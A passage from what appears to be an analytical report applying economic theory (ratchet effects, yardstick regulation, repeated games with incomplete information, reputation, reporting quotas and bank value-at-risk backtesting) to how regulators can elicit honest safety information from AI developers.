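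The ratchet effect can arise even if the developer initially knows no more than the regulator. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) models an employer and a worker who are equally unsure how hard a new job is. If the worker secretly puts in less effort, the employer takes the poor results as a sign that the job is hard and offers a more generous contract next time. Steeper rewards for good results would discourage this, but they could lead the worker to overwork now and quit if the next contract is too demanding. Bhaskar shows that when neither side can commit, no payment scheme secures a moderate level of effort in the first period. By analogy, a developer that put little work into safeguards for a new kind of model could make them look harder to build than they are.

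### Fixed review periods

The simplest remedy is to fix the terms for several rounds. If the review period covers both rounds of the concession example, the regulator can offer 2 in both and the public gets 4.8 + 4.8d. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche noted in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (2003) that British regulatory contracts were unusually long but typically lasted no more than five to seven years.

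Fixed terms are less attractive when the technology changes quickly. Suppose that, with probability z, the next generation of models is more dangerous and safeguards are worth 20 in the second round instead of 10. In that case, only cheap types install them under the fixed offer of 2, and the public gains an extra 6 on average. If the regulator were free to set new terms, every model would have safeguards and the public would gain an extra 10. Fixing the terms saves the public 0.8d but costs it 4zd, so it is worthwhile only if z is below 20%.

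A contract could in principle set different terms for each kind of model, but Laffont and Tirole give new technologies as an example of what parties may find difficult or impossible to describe in advance.

A contract may also fail because both sides want to change it. After a developer has refused an offer of 2, it would accept slightly more than 6, and the public would gain almost 4. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche doubt that anyone can prevent revisions that benefit both parties. If low-cost developers expect such a revision, they will hold out for it.

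### Promises not to use what a developer reveals

A regulator could instead promise that nothing a developer reveals will affect the terms it is offered later. This differs from a promise not to punish past conduct, which is a matter of leniency in enforcement. In the concession example, a regulator that kept its promise about later terms would make the same second offer to every developer. A cheap type would then gain nothing by refusing the first offer, and the public would again get 4.8 + 4.8d.

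It is difficult to get developers to believe the promise. *Regulatory Innovation in Telecommunications* points out that government agencies may find it harder than private parties do to make credible long-term commitments, because political forces can change policies and procedures. As a safeguard, a separate body could hold the reports and keep them from the officials who set standards. But those officials would then know less about a technology that may have changed since they last set the rules, and after a serious accident they would probably face strong pressure to look at the reports.

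*Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1987) proposes a more limited bargain. The firm agrees not to quit, and the regulator agrees to let the firm at least break even at the costs it revealed earlier. This stops firms from collecting the first-round payment and then quitting. With d = 1.5, an expensive type that posed as cheap would gain 2 in the first round and then have to install safeguards for a payment of 2, losing 4 × 1.5 = 6. Baron and Besanko give an example in which both sides prefer this bargain to what they could achieve without commitment.

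In the concession example, the bargain makes separation possible at d = 1.5, but the public would get 10.8 from it, less than the 11.2 from offering 6 and then 2. If the technology changes, the developer may also be bound to terms based on costs that no longer apply.

### A tougher regulator

Legislators could also appoint a regulator that cares less about company profits than they do. Fiocco and Strausz show that this can work, even though developers hide their costs out of fear of a tough regulator. A tougher regulator is less tempted to raise its offer after a refusal, so cheap types have less reason to hold out. In the concession example, a regulator that counted half of developers' profits as a public benefit would offer 6 whenever fewer than two-thirds of those that refused were cheap types, while one that ignored profits would do so only when fewer than half were.

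According to Fiocco and Strausz, appointing a tough regulator helps only when developers with low safeguard costs are common and the second round matters enough. Even then, some of these developers refuse the first offer and go without safeguards. With a new technology, legislators may not know whether such developers are common, so they could appoint a tough regulator when a lenient one would have got more safeguards installed.

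### Comparison with rival developers

The most powerful remedy in theory is to compare developers with one another, which economists call yardstick regulation. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche consider firms whose costs tend to be high or low together. A firm that claims high costs receives a bonus if its rival also claims high costs and pays a penalty if its rival claims low costs. A firm that really has high costs breaks even on these payments on average, but a low-cost firm that claims high costs expects to lose money on them because its rival probably has low costs too.

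Suppose that in 100 pairs of developers, both have low costs in 50 pairs, both have high costs in 30, and one has low costs and the other high costs in the remaining 20. A low-cost developer's rival then has low costs with probability 5/6, and a high-cost developer's rival has low costs with probability 1/4. Let d be 0.75. In both rounds, the regulator offers 2 to developers that report low costs and 6 to those that report high costs. In the first round, a developer that reports high costs also receives 3 if its rival reports high costs and pays 9 if its rival reports low costs. The developers accept these terms before either knows what the other will report.

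An expensive type that reports honestly expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0 from the gamble. A cheap type that lies gains 4 in the first round and expects 4 × 0.75 = 3 from the second, a total of 7. But it also expects to lose (5/6) × 9 − (1/6) × 3 = 7 on the gamble, so it has nothing to gain by lying. All developers install safeguards in both rounds without earning a rent. The public averages 11.2 per developer, compared with 7.8 from separating the types without yardsticks and 8.4 under a binding rule. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche prove that a single test of this kind at the start is enough to make the regulator's inability to commit irrelevant, however many rounds follow and however weakly costs are related.

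The proof assumes that the regulator can impose penalties of any size. In the example, the penalty rises from 9 to 21 if costs are less closely related, with 40 pairs both cheap, 20 both expensive and 40 mixed. It also rises with the number of later rounds, because developers then have more to gain by lying. A start-up might be unable to pay it. Rapid technical change could raise the penalty further if developers adopt different methods, because one company's costs would then be less useful for predicting another's.

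Developers could also collude. If two low-cost developers both report high costs, each gains 4 plus a bonus of 3 in the first round and the equivalent of another 3 in the second, for a total of 10 instead of nothing. Bhaskar cites workplace studies in which workers jointly enforced low output and punished anyone who worked faster, which suggests that even large groups can collude to defeat a yardstick. A handful of frontier developers might find collusion easier, though competition law could deter them.

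Yardsticks may also discourage developers from making safeguards cheaper. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche cite work by Dalen and by Sobel on firms that can invest to lower their costs. If the regulator cannot commit to a scheme before firms invest, it will later take the whole benefit. In the concession example, a developer might spend 3 on research that cuts the cost of its safeguards from 6 to 2. The regulator would then cut its payment by the same 4, leaving the developer worse off by the 3 it spent.

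## How using private information gives it away

The ratchet effect is one example of a more general problem. Over many rounds, anything a developer does differently because of what it knows can give its secret away. If it always skips the test that its models would fail, a regulator that can see which tests it runs will eventually guess why. But the developer profits from a secret only by acting on it, so it has to decide how much of its knowledge to use. Game theorists have solved this problem for long games between two sides with opposed interests.

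### A theory from arms control

Between 1966 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote a series of reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was interested in gradual disarmament. The reports are collected in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann, 1995). According to the publisher's summary, neither side in such disarmament talks knew what an agreement would be worth to it, because it was unsure of the other's arsenal and weapons technology.

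In the basic model, chance picks a state once, with probabilities that both sides know, and only one side, the informed side, learns which state it is. The two sides then play the same game repeatedly. After each round they see each other's actions, but the uninformed side need not see its own payoff. Whatever one side gains the other loses, and each wants the best average payoff over a very long time.

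Renault (2018), a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates the model with small tables of payoffs, which can be explained with an example about safeguards. Every month, a developer takes one of two safeguards, A or B, offline. Only one of them matters, and only the developer knows which. The regulator has enough staff to cover for one safeguard a month and must choose without knowing which is offline. If the safeguard that matters is offline and uncovered, the developer gains 1 and the public loses 1. Otherwise, nobody gains or loses. At the end of the month, the regulator learns from the developer's log which safeguard was offline, but cannot see whether the public was harmed.

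| Developer's gain | A matters, regulator covers B | A matters, regulator covers A | B matters, regulator covers B | B matters, regulator covers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A offline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes B offline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the regulator's probability that A is the important safeguard, and suppose it starts at 1/2. If the game lasted one month, the developer would take the important safeguard offline and the regulator would cover the wrong one half the time, so the developer would average 1/2. In a long game, doing this in the first month shows the regulator which safeguard is important. The regulator covers it from then on, and the developer's average falls towards 0.

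The developer does better by ignoring what it knows and tossing a coin each month to choose which safeguard to take offline. It then takes the important one offline half the time, and the regulator covers the wrong one in half of those months, so the developer averages 1/4. However long the regulator studies the log, it cannot learn which safeguard is important. The developer cannot guarantee a higher long-run average than 1/4, so it does best by never using its knowledge.

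The opposite holds if the signs of the payoffs are reversed. Suppose the developer must pay the public 2 whenever the important safeguard goes offline uncovered, so that each time the developer loses a net 1 and the public gains a net 1. A developer that uses its knowledge to take the unimportant safeguard offline every month loses nothing, whereas one that chose by coin toss would lose 1/4 a month on average. The regulator immediately learns which safeguard is important but cannot exploit that knowledge.

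### Stretching a string over the graph

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases and those in between. Let u(p) be the informed side's average payoff if it ignores what it knows and both sides play as well as they can. In the original safeguard game, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2. By the theorem, the informed side's average payoff in a long game is the *concavification* of u, written cav u(p).

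The value of cav u(p) is the height at p of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u from p = 0 to p = 1. The string lies on the curve where the curve bulges upwards, and crosses any dips in a straight line.

In the original safeguard game, the curve is an arch that rises from 0 to 1/4 and falls back to 0. The string lies on the curve everywhere, so revealing information never helps. With the signs reversed, the curve is a bowl that sinks to −1/4 in the middle. The string runs across at 0 and touches the curve only at the ends, where the regulator knows the state for certain.

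The straight stretches correspond to revealing information, because the informed side can choose how its behaviour moves the other side's belief. It can produce any set of posteriors whose average, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior. Its payoff is then the same weighted average of the values of u at those posteriors, which is a point on a straight line between them. The developer's 9.25 in the release example, where it could commit to a reporting rule, comes from the same mathematics.

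Sometimes the informed side should reveal only part of what it knows. In an example from Renault, again retold as a story about regulation, a developer uses method A or method B every month, and only it knows which one suits its model. The regulator chooses among three rules:

- Rule 1 gives the developer 4 if A suits its model and 0 if B does.
- Rule 2 gives it 0 if A suits its model and 4 if B does.
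- Rule 3 gives it 2 if it used the method that suits its model and costs it 2 if it used the other.

A developer that always uses the right method reveals what it knows, and the regulator switches to whichever of the first two rules gives the developer 0. A developer that ignores what it knows does no better, because the regulator uses rule 3, under which the gains from right choices and the losses from wrong ones cancel out.

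The developer should instead pick the right method with probability 3/4 at the start and never switch. If the regulator sees method A, it believes with probability 3/4 that A suits the model. Rule 1 would then give the developer 3 on average, and rules 2 and 3 would each give it 1, so the developer gets at least 1 every month. The curve is shaped like an M, with peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. The string runs flat between the peaks, one unit above the dip at p = 1/2.

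| Game, at p = 1/2 | Developer ignores its knowledge | Developer reveals everything | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safeguard game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, by revealing nothing |
| Safeguard game with signs reversed | −1/4 | 0 | 0, by revealing everything |
| Three rules | 0 | 0 | 1, by revealing part |

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) show in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that under many other long-run objectives, the informed side can also get the most it can guarantee itself by revealing information only once, at the start. Under some of these objectives, however, the uninformed side may be unable to keep it from getting more.

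### How fast the advantage fades

In a game of limited length, the developer can do better than cav u(p) because it can use its secret when the regulator has little time left to respond. In the original safeguard game, its best average is 0.5 over one month, 0.375 over two and 0.333 over three. It can achieve each average by tossing a coin every month until the last, when it uses its secret. Renault notes that the informed side's average never rises as the game gets longer.

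He also gives a limit on the extra gain. Over n rounds, the informed side's average payoff exceeds cav u(p) by at most

M × (the sum of √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) over all states k) / √n,

where M is the largest payoff in the tables, ignoring signs, and pₖ is the prior probability of state k. In the safeguard game at p = 1/2, this comes to 1/√n. The developer can therefore average at most 0.35 over 100 months and 0.26 over 10,000.

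The square root appears because the squares of all the movements in the regulator's belief, p, add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), or 0.25 here. This limit holds because a regulator that reasons correctly cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction. If it did, it would already have changed its mind. The limit allows 100 movements of 0.05 each or 10,000 of 0.005. In any month, the developer's extra gain from its knowledge is at most twice the average movement that its action causes, so the gain is at most 0.1 a month over 100 months and 0.01 a month over 10,000.

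The informed side's total gain can keep growing even as its average gain per round approaches 0. In one game that Renault describes, its long-run average is 0, but over n rounds it averages about 0.4/√n per round when the two states are equally likely. Its total gain is therefore about 4 over 100 rounds and about 40 over 10,000.

This argument assumes that the regulator knows the developer's strategy, which it needs to update its belief. But the regulator can protect itself without that knowledge by using a method based on a theorem by David Blackwell. In the safeguard game, the regulator keeps two tallies, one of what the public would have lost if A matters and one of what it would have lost if B matters. Whenever only one tally averages more than 1/4 a month, the regulator covers that safeguard. If both do, it chooses between them at random, favouring the one further above 1/4. In the long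 run, the developer can't make the public lose more than an average of 1/4 a month, whichever safeguard matters, even though the regulator may never find out which one does.

AI regulators may not have enough rounds for this to help them much. California and New York will receive only about 40 quarterly summaries from each developer in ten years. If each summary counted as one round of the safeguard game, the limit would still allow the developer to average 0.41.

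Long-run averages also give little weight to a single disaster. A loss of 100 in one round adds only 0.01 to the average over 10,000 rounds. If one release mattered far more than the others, a developer could act for years as if it had no private information, then use that information for that release. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about routine conduct than about rare decisions with very high stakes.

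### Where regulation differs from the model

Developers and regulators also share some interests, such as the unrestricted release of low-risk models, and when interests overlap the theory no longer gives a single answer. Renault describes equilibria called joint plans, in which the informed side sends a message at the start and both sides then follow an agreed course, with punishment for departing from it. The message is credible only if the informed side could not do better by sending a different one. The two-player model always has at least one such equilibrium and may have many.

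Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, studies patient players in games where the uninformed side's payoffs don't depend on the secret. The concession example is such a game, since safeguards are worth 10 to the public whichever type of developer installs them. Pęski finds that the set of equilibrium payoffs is typically larger when players discount the future even slightly than when they don't discount it at all. When interests are mixed, then, the theory can rule out some outcomes but can't predict which of the rest will occur.

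The regulator may also have secrets, such as a complaint from one of the developer's employees. When both sides have private information, a long game may have no single value. In one of Renault's examples, one side can guarantee itself at most −1/4, while the other cannot guarantee to hold the first side's payoff below 0. A game can lack a value even if the regulator's only secret is the prior it started with.

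A secret also loses its value more slowly if the facts keep changing. Suppose the important safeguard may switch each month and only the developer notices. If it switches with probability 1/2, last month's log is useless to the regulator and the developer averages 1/2 indefinitely. If the probability is 1/3, the developer averages 0.4, compared with 1/4 if the important safeguard never changes. For a probability of 1/10, Renault lists the exact value as an open question. Private knowledge about each new model's dangers should therefore remain an advantage for longer than private knowledge about a developer's permanent traits.

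The most important difference may be in what regulators can observe. The theorem suits AI regulation in that it doesn't require the regulator to see harm, but in the safeguard game the regulator has an accurate log of the developer's actions. Aumann and Maschler also covered the case where the uninformed side sees only imperfect signals of the other side's actions. The informed side can then use its knowledge without revealing it, as long as the signals stay the same. If the regulator had no log or other evidence of which safeguard was offline, the developer could take the important one offline every month and average 1/2 indefinitely. Imperfect signals can also make the informed side's extra gain shrink with the cube root of the number of rounds instead of the square root, so that cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 100.

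State regulators are closer to this case than to the original game, at least for internal models, because they receive periodic summaries and no record of daily decisions. The tamper-evident logs that federal agencies recommended in October 2026 would provide that record, but only to regulators with access to them.

### When officials come and go

Regulatory agencies last for decades, but the officials who run them may stay only a few years and care mostly about what happens in their own term. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, models the extreme case, in which the uninformed side is a succession of players who each serve for one round. He credits Jean-Pierre Beaud and Sylvain Sorin with studying the same question in 2000. If everyone can see all past actions, turnover does not change the developer's average payoff, because its actions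 reveal just as much whoever is watching.

Turnover matters when officials must give up some payoff to get information. Waizmann's main example has the same payoffs as the safeguard game, but the uninformed side normally sees nothing. It also has a third option, which in the safeguard story would be a full investigation. The public loses 2 by investigating and the developer gains 2, because the game is zero-sum, but the investigation shows which safeguard was offline.

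A regulator that expects to be around for a long time would investigate occasionally, at random. Investigating one month in a hundred would lower the public's average payoff by only about 0.02 a month, and would eventually catch a developer that kept using its secret. The developer's long-run average payoff is then 1/4, as in the original game. An official who serves for one month never investigates, because investigating lowers the public's payoff that month and benefits only successors. The developer can therefore use its secret every month without revealing it, and averages 1/2.

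Poor records can have the same effect. Suppose the agency's file shows only whether the safeguard that went offline was covered. An official who knows which safeguard the predecessor covered can work out which one was offline. But if the file leaves out the predecessor's choice, "covered" could refer to either safeguard. At p = 1/2, Waizmann finds an equilibrium in which the developer again averages 1/2 instead of 1/4. An agency would therefore benefit from recording its own checks as carefully as developers' reports.

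Real turnover is slower than this, and an agency can require investigations as a matter of policy, whatever individual officials prefer. Waizmann also shows that some games have several equilibria, and that in some of these the informed side gains nothing from turnover. His results identify a risk for agencies that let short-serving officials decide whether to carry out costly investigations, but they don't show how large that risk is in practice.

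### Companies that leave decisions to an algorithm

In the original safeguard game, the developer keeps its secret by considering what its actions reveal, which a simple learning algorithm doesn't do. In *Robust Learning with Private Information*, Okumura (2026) studies a company that has a fixed secret, such as how much it values a product, and lets a *no-regret* algorithm make its decisions. In the long run, such an algorithm's average payoff is at least about as high as the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of offers.

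The concession example shows how an uninformed regulator could exploit this. Suppose it makes 10,000 offers in a row, and the first hundred are all 4. A cheap type gains 2 from each offer of 4 it accepts, so its algorithm learns to accept. An expensive type loses 2, so its algorithm learns to refuse. Once the regulator can tell them apart, it offers 2.1 to the cheap type and 6.1 to the expensive type for the remaining 9,900 rounds. Both algorithms learn to accept, and each developer gains only 0.1 a round. A cheap type that understood the ratchet effect might have refused the offers of 4 to avoid being identified.

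Okumura proves that every no-regret algorithm is vulnerable, including those that earlier researchers had found safe from manipulation in other settings, such as when the secret changes every round. If an offer stays the same for long enough, the algorithm has to settle on nearly the best response to it, and that response depends on the secret. Against an opponent that knows the algorithm and plays as well as it can, the company's average gain falls to zero in the long run, whatever the company's type.

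Okumura proposes an algorithm that first tries every action in an order that doesn't depend on the secret. It then learns as usual, but stops trading for good if the terms drift from those it saw at the start. Against an opponent that adapts its terms, this guarantees the company at least what it would earn in the long run under the opponent's best one-round terms. In the concession example, a cheap type would keep 4 a round if 30% of developers were cheap types, but nothing if 60% were.

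The attack requires thousands of offers tailored to one company, and Okumura's examples are online advertising auctions and short-term rentals. AI developers deal with regulators far less often, and usually through people, so the result would matter for regulation mainly if companies automated those dealings. The remedy would also be harder for developers to use, because it depends on a believable threat to walk away permanently, which could mean giving up all their customers in a state.

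## Reputation and the testing of a developer's record

A regulator that can't check a report when it arrives may still find out later whether it was true. If each model's risk is independent of the others, the regulator can't use one model's risk to predict the next, but it can learn whether the developer tells the truth. Suppose in the release example every model's true risk becomes known before the next report is due. The regulator believes "low-risk" reports until one proves false, and from then on requires safeguards on all of that developer's models.

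An honest developer gains 4.2 per model on average from being believed, while it could gain 6 at once by reporting falsely. Let d again be the weight the developer gives to the next model relative to the current one. Losing the regulator's trust then reduces the value of the developer's future payoffs by 4.2 × d/(1 − d), which is more than 6 if d is above about 0.59. Above that level, honest reporting is an equilibrium and both sides average 8.2 without fines or inspections.

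### Saving up trust for the model that matters

This calculation assumes that every model is equally important. With d at 0.9, the developer would lose 37.8 if it lost trust, so it reports honestly about ordinary models. But if one model were more than 6.3 times as important as each of the others, the developer would gain more than 37.8 by lying about it, and would lie.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how someone decides whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. In Sobel's theory, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but they sometimes benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built. The theory explains why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts and when they break down.

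Suppose a developer will release ten models, and the tenth matters ten times as much to both the developer and the regulator as each of the others. Half of all developers never lie, and the rest are opportunists that care only about their payoffs. The regulator cannot tell the two kinds apart. An opportunist could gain 6 by lying about a high-risk model among the first nine, but it would lose the regulator's trust, which is worth 60 on the tenth. It therefore tells the truth about the first nine and lies about the tenth if that one is high-risk.

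The regulator learns nothing about the developer's motives from the nine honest reports, because both kinds of developer make them. It still permits free release of the tenth model after a "low-risk" report, as it did in a single round when half of developers were honest. The public averages 46 on that model, compared with 82 if every developer were honest and 40 if the regulator required safeguards whatever the report.

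If honest developers are rarer, opportunists have to earn the regulator's trust before they can exploit it. Suppose only 20% of developers are honest and there are two models, the second again ten times as important. The regulator will trust a report on the second model only if it thinks the developer is honest with probability at least 5/12. A developer can improve its reputation only by admitting that its first model is high-risk. A true "low-risk" report doesn't help, because an opportunist would have made the same report. In equilibrium, opportunists admit to 35% of their high-risk first models, so an admission raises a developer's reputation from 20% to exactly 5/12. The regulator then believes a "low-risk" report on the second model one time in ten, which makes an opportunist indifferent between gaining 6 now and a one-in-ten chance of gaining 60 later.

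So a long series of accurate safety claims is weaker evidence of honesty than admissions of bad news. But an opportunist also has a reason to admit bad news about models that don't matter much. A developer's record on earlier models is therefore least reliable as a guide to what it will say about its most capable model, which is probably also its most valuable.

### How much lying a good record can support

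In the ten-model example, a single lie ends the regulator's trust. A patient developer would do better if it could lie occasionally and still be believed. The persuasion rule described earlier allows this, giving the developer 9.25 and the public only 4, but it works only if the developer can commit to following it.

If the regulator knows the developer's motives, a public record cannot replace a binding rule. The regulator can see that a report was false, but not whether a binding rule would have prescribed that lie. If false reports had no consequences, the developer would lie about every high-risk model. The regulator therefore has to trust the developer less after a false report, and this loss of trust cancels everything the developer gained by lying. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) uses an earlier result by Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin to show that such a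 developer, however patient, can never do better than by always telling the truth. In the release example, the developer therefore gets at most 8.2.

The limit disappears when the sender has a lying cost that is permanent and that only it knows. Pei studies a repeated version of the prosecutor's problem. Each round, the sender learns whether a new case is good or bad and recommends an action, and a new receiver decides whether to follow the recommendation. Later receivers see all past recommendations and what the facts turned out to be. Every type of sender prefers to lie about bad cases if the receiver will believe it. Let p be the share of good cases, c the sender's own lying cost and c₁ the highest lying cost that receivers consider possible, with both costs measured as fractions of the gain from lying. For a very patient sender, the highest equilibrium payoff is close to

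p × [1 + (c₁ − c) / (2p + c₁(1 − 2p))].

In the earlier example, a binding rule let the prosecutor raise the conviction rate from 30%, the share of defendants who were guilty, to 60%. The table shows what he could achieve without a binding rule if he did not mind lying.

| Highest lying cost that judges consider possible, as a share of the gain from lying | Most convictions a patient prosecutor without qualms can get |
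|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 58% |
| Just below 1 | Nearly 60% |

The prosecutor profits from the judges' belief that he might be more scrupulous than he is. If he is patient enough, it doesn't matter how likely they think this is. He needs longer to build a reputation when they consider it improbable, but a patient prosecutor gives little weight to the early rounds.

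In the equilibrium Pei constructs, receivers at first trust the sender, and every type of sender sometimes admits bad cases and sometimes lies about them. The scrupulous type tells the truth slightly more often, so each admission improves the sender's reputation and each lie damages it. An unscrupulous sender can therefore lie, rebuild its reputation with a few admissions, and lie again. This phase ends when the sender has either earned a perfect reputation or told too many lies. The sender eventually stops deceiving receivers, but the phase lasts longer when the sender is more patient.

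A lie in the release example gains the developer 6. The condition is therefore that the regulator thinks the developer's qualms about a false report might offset almost all of that gain, but no more than that. Pei's results extend to any receiver who gains by following a recommendation in good cases and loses in bad ones, so they should apply here. A patient developer without qualms could then average close to 9.25, but only by lying almost as often as the persuasion rule allows, which would leave the public with about 4. The public would then have gained almost nothing from learning afterwards whether each report was true.

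This is the best outcome for the developer, but the theory doesn't predict that it will happen, because honest reporting is also an equilibrium when the developer is patient. Pei calls the main result a proof of concept because it covers a special class of games. It also requires receivers who care only about the current round, although an earlier draft, *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020), adds that the results survive if a single long-lived receiver gives a little weight to the future. In other models, where both sides are patient, the receiver can punish the sender by making it give up some payoff to the receiver. A regulator that expects to deal with a company for decades is therefore in a stronger position than the receivers in Pei's model.

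Very honest senders can also limit what dishonest ones gain. Suppose senders can only recommend an action, and receivers think some senders are ethical, meaning that their aversion to lying outweighs the gain from it. Pei finds that if all ethical senders are equally averse to lying, the others can reach their best persuasion payoff only if that aversion is at most twice the gain. Above that level, ethical senders tell the truth so reliably that the others can't lie and still be mistaken for them. But if senders can also say at the start whether they are ethical, there is an equilibrium in which they answer truthfully and this protection disappears.

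The form of the record also matters. Best and Quigley (2024), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, find that persuasion often requires wasteful punishment when all feedback on past accuracy is public, and contrast this with records that publish only coarse summary statistics. Such summaries can greatly help the sender. Suppose an agency certifies a developer as reliable if at most one in five of its "low-risk" reports proves false. Out of 100 models, the developer could report 70 low-risk models and 17 high-risk ones as "low-risk" and keep its certificate. The developer would average 9.22 and the public 4.12. An 80% accuracy standard therefore gives the developer nearly all the benefit of reporting, though it seems a natural choice because it is the point at which the regulator is willing to permit free release.

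### A quota on good news

A regulator can also limit lying without learning which reports were false. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) combine many independent copies of the same decision and require people to give each answer as often as the known odds imply. In the release example, the developer could call only 70 of its next 100 models "low-risk", and the regulator would enforce this limit by counting the reports.

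Under a quota, each "low-risk" report a developer uses on one model leaves one fewer for its other models. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that people then do best by being as truthful as possible, and that the payoffs in every equilibrium approach the intended ones as the number of decisions grows. Their method needs no payments, and groups cannot manipulate it by colluding.

However, their theorem covers private information about people's own preferences, while the developer's private information is about danger to the public. Whether a quota produces honest reports about danger depends on how the danger affects the developer. Suppose exactly 70 of the 100 models are low-risk, and only the developer's payoff from free release of a high-risk model differs from the usual payoffs.

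| Developer's payoff from free release of a high-risk model | Models it calls "low-risk" | Public's average if the regulator follows the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any 70, since all choices pay the same | Between −0.8 and 8.2 |
| 8, because it bears some of the harm | The 70 low-risk ones | 8.2 |
| 13, because riskier models are more profitable | All 30 high-risk ones and 40 low-risk ones | −0.8 |

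In the first row, the developer gets 820 in total whichever 70 models it names. Telling the truth is therefore one of many best replies, and the regulator has no particular reason to expect it. A developer that picked 70 names at random would leave the public with an average of 1.9.

In the second row, telling the truth is the developer's only best reply, even though it bears very little of the harm. Without a quota, a developer that gets 8 from releasing a high-risk model freely and 4 from releasing it with safeguards would lie. With the quota, each high-risk model that it calls "low-risk" takes the place of a low-risk one worth 10, so lying lowers its payoff by 2. A developer under a quota does better by being honest if it expects to bear any share of the damage, whereas without a quota it would have to expect to bear more than a fifth.

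In the third row, a quota is worse than no reports. The developer uses its limited number of favorable reports on the models it most wants to release, which are the high-risk ones. A regulator that suspected this would require safeguards on every model. Liability could make the developer report honestly if it expected to bear more than a tenth of the damage, which would cancel its extra profit of 3 on each high-risk model. Without a quota, the same developer would have to expect to bear more than three-tenths.

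A quota also forces some false reports, because the true number of low-risk models is rarely exactly 70 in 100. If 75 are low-risk, the developer must call five of them "high-risk". On average, a developer has to misreport about 4% of its models if it has 100, and about 11% if it has ten. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the original paper and confirmed that the share of false reports shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. But an AI developer is unlikely to release 100 frontier models under the same rules.

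The right quota is also hard to set. Suppose the regulator based it on an industry average of 70% low-risk models. A careful developer whose models are low-risk 90% of the time would have to put unnecessary safeguards on 20 models in every 100, while a careless developer with only 50 low-risk models in 100 could release 20 high-risk ones without safeguards. Quotas would therefore suit frequent, similar decisions better than decisions about whole models. For example, a quota could limit how many of a developer's thousands of internal changes it classifies as minor, provided that the regulator knows roughly what share should be minor.

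### How banks reported their own trading risk

Banks offer a test of both ideas, because they have long reported their own risk to supervisors who later compare the reports with what happened. A bank's *value at risk*, or VaR, is an estimate of how much it could lose from market movements. At the 99% level, its trading losses should exceed the reported figure on only one day in 100, and each day they do is called an *exception*. A higher VaR requires the bank to hold more capital, so it has a reason to report a low one, and it can do so because it chooses many of the assumptions in its model.

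In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out rules for backtesting banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates. Supervisors counted exceptions, the days on which a bank's loss exceeded its VaR, over the past 250 trading days. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the consequences for the bank's required capital, which was its ten-day VaR times a multiplier.

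| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | What the supervisor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | No special scrutiny |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 | Expected the bank to show that its model was sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | Treated the model as inaccurate and could suspend its use |

Even with 250 results a year, the test can misclassify banks. If exceptions on different days are independent, a bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of having five or more in a year, which would take it out of the green zone. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

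The penalty was also modest. Suppose a bank would need capital of 100 if it reported its VaR honestly. By understating its VaR by 20%, it could reduce that to 80. If it reached the red zone and kept understating by the same amount, it would need 80 × 4/3, or about 107. The main deterrents were probably the extra scrutiny and the possibility of losing permission to use its own model.

Begley and colleagues collected quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, 497 observations in all. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk (VaR), but it should not have more exceptions, which are days when its losses exceed the reported VaR. The number of exceptions can therefore be used to test whether a bank's reported VaR was too low, however risky the bank was.

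| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| 2002–2013 | 0.54 |

Over the whole period, the banks had about as many exceptions as they should have had, but far too few in calm years and far too many during the financial crisis. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run frequency would have found nothing wrong. A quota could fail in the same way, because a firm can use its permitted number of false reports when they benefit it most. The banks' excellent record at the end of 2006 also would not have helped anyone predict the exceptions that followed.

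This pattern could have arisen without dishonesty, because a model based on several years of past prices overstates risk after markets calm down and understates it when a crisis starts. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with itself in other quarters and with other banks in the same quarter. They found that after a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate that a bank in this position reported a VaR about 20% too low. The effect was stronger for banks with large trading businesses and for those whose share price had recently fallen, both of which had more to gain from saving capital. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

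The banks that lost capital may have had the worst models. To separate bad models from bad incentives, the study compares banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank just below the boundary can still avoid extra scrutiny, while one just above it expects that scrutiny anyway and has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks with up to three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. In a narrower band around the boundary, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

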